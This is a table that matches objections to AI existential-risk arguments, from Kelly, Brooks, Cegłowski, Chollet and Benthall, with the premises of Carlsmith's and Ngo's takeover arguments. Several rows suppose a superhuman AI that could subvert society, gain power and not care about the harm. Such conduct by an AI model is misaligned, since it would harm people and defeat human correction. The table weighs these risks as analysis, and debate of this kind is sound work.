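| Intelligence cannot grow without limit | Kelly | Dropped | The limit only has to be some way above people |
| Intelligence has no single scale | Kelly | Dropped by Carlsmith, kept by Ngo | Carlsmith looks at particular tasks; Ngo's premise 1 compares intelligence overall |
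| A machine clever enough to subvert society would understand the harm and avoid it | Brooks | Kept | Premise 3, where the dispute is now about whether it would care |
| Great intelligence does not bring great power | Cegłowski, Chollet | Kept | Ngo's premise 4; it also makes premise 5 less likely |
| Less capable, annoying machines will come first and people will adjust | Brooks | Kept | Premise 5, on whether people correct failures in time |
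| Complex minds have complex motives | Cegłowski | Probability only | Premises 3 and 4, since the motives might include scruples |
| Human-level or superhuman AI is a long way off | Kelly, Brooks | Probability only | Premise 1, which has a lower bar for ability |
| Specialised machines will do better than general ones | Kelly | Probability only | Premise 2, since specialists can together form one planner |
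| Self-improvement soon meets bottlenecks | Chollet, Benthall | Probability only | Premise 5, since slower progress gives people more time |
| Experiments and factories take time, however clever the machine | Kelly, Brooks | Probability only | Premise 5, for the same reason |
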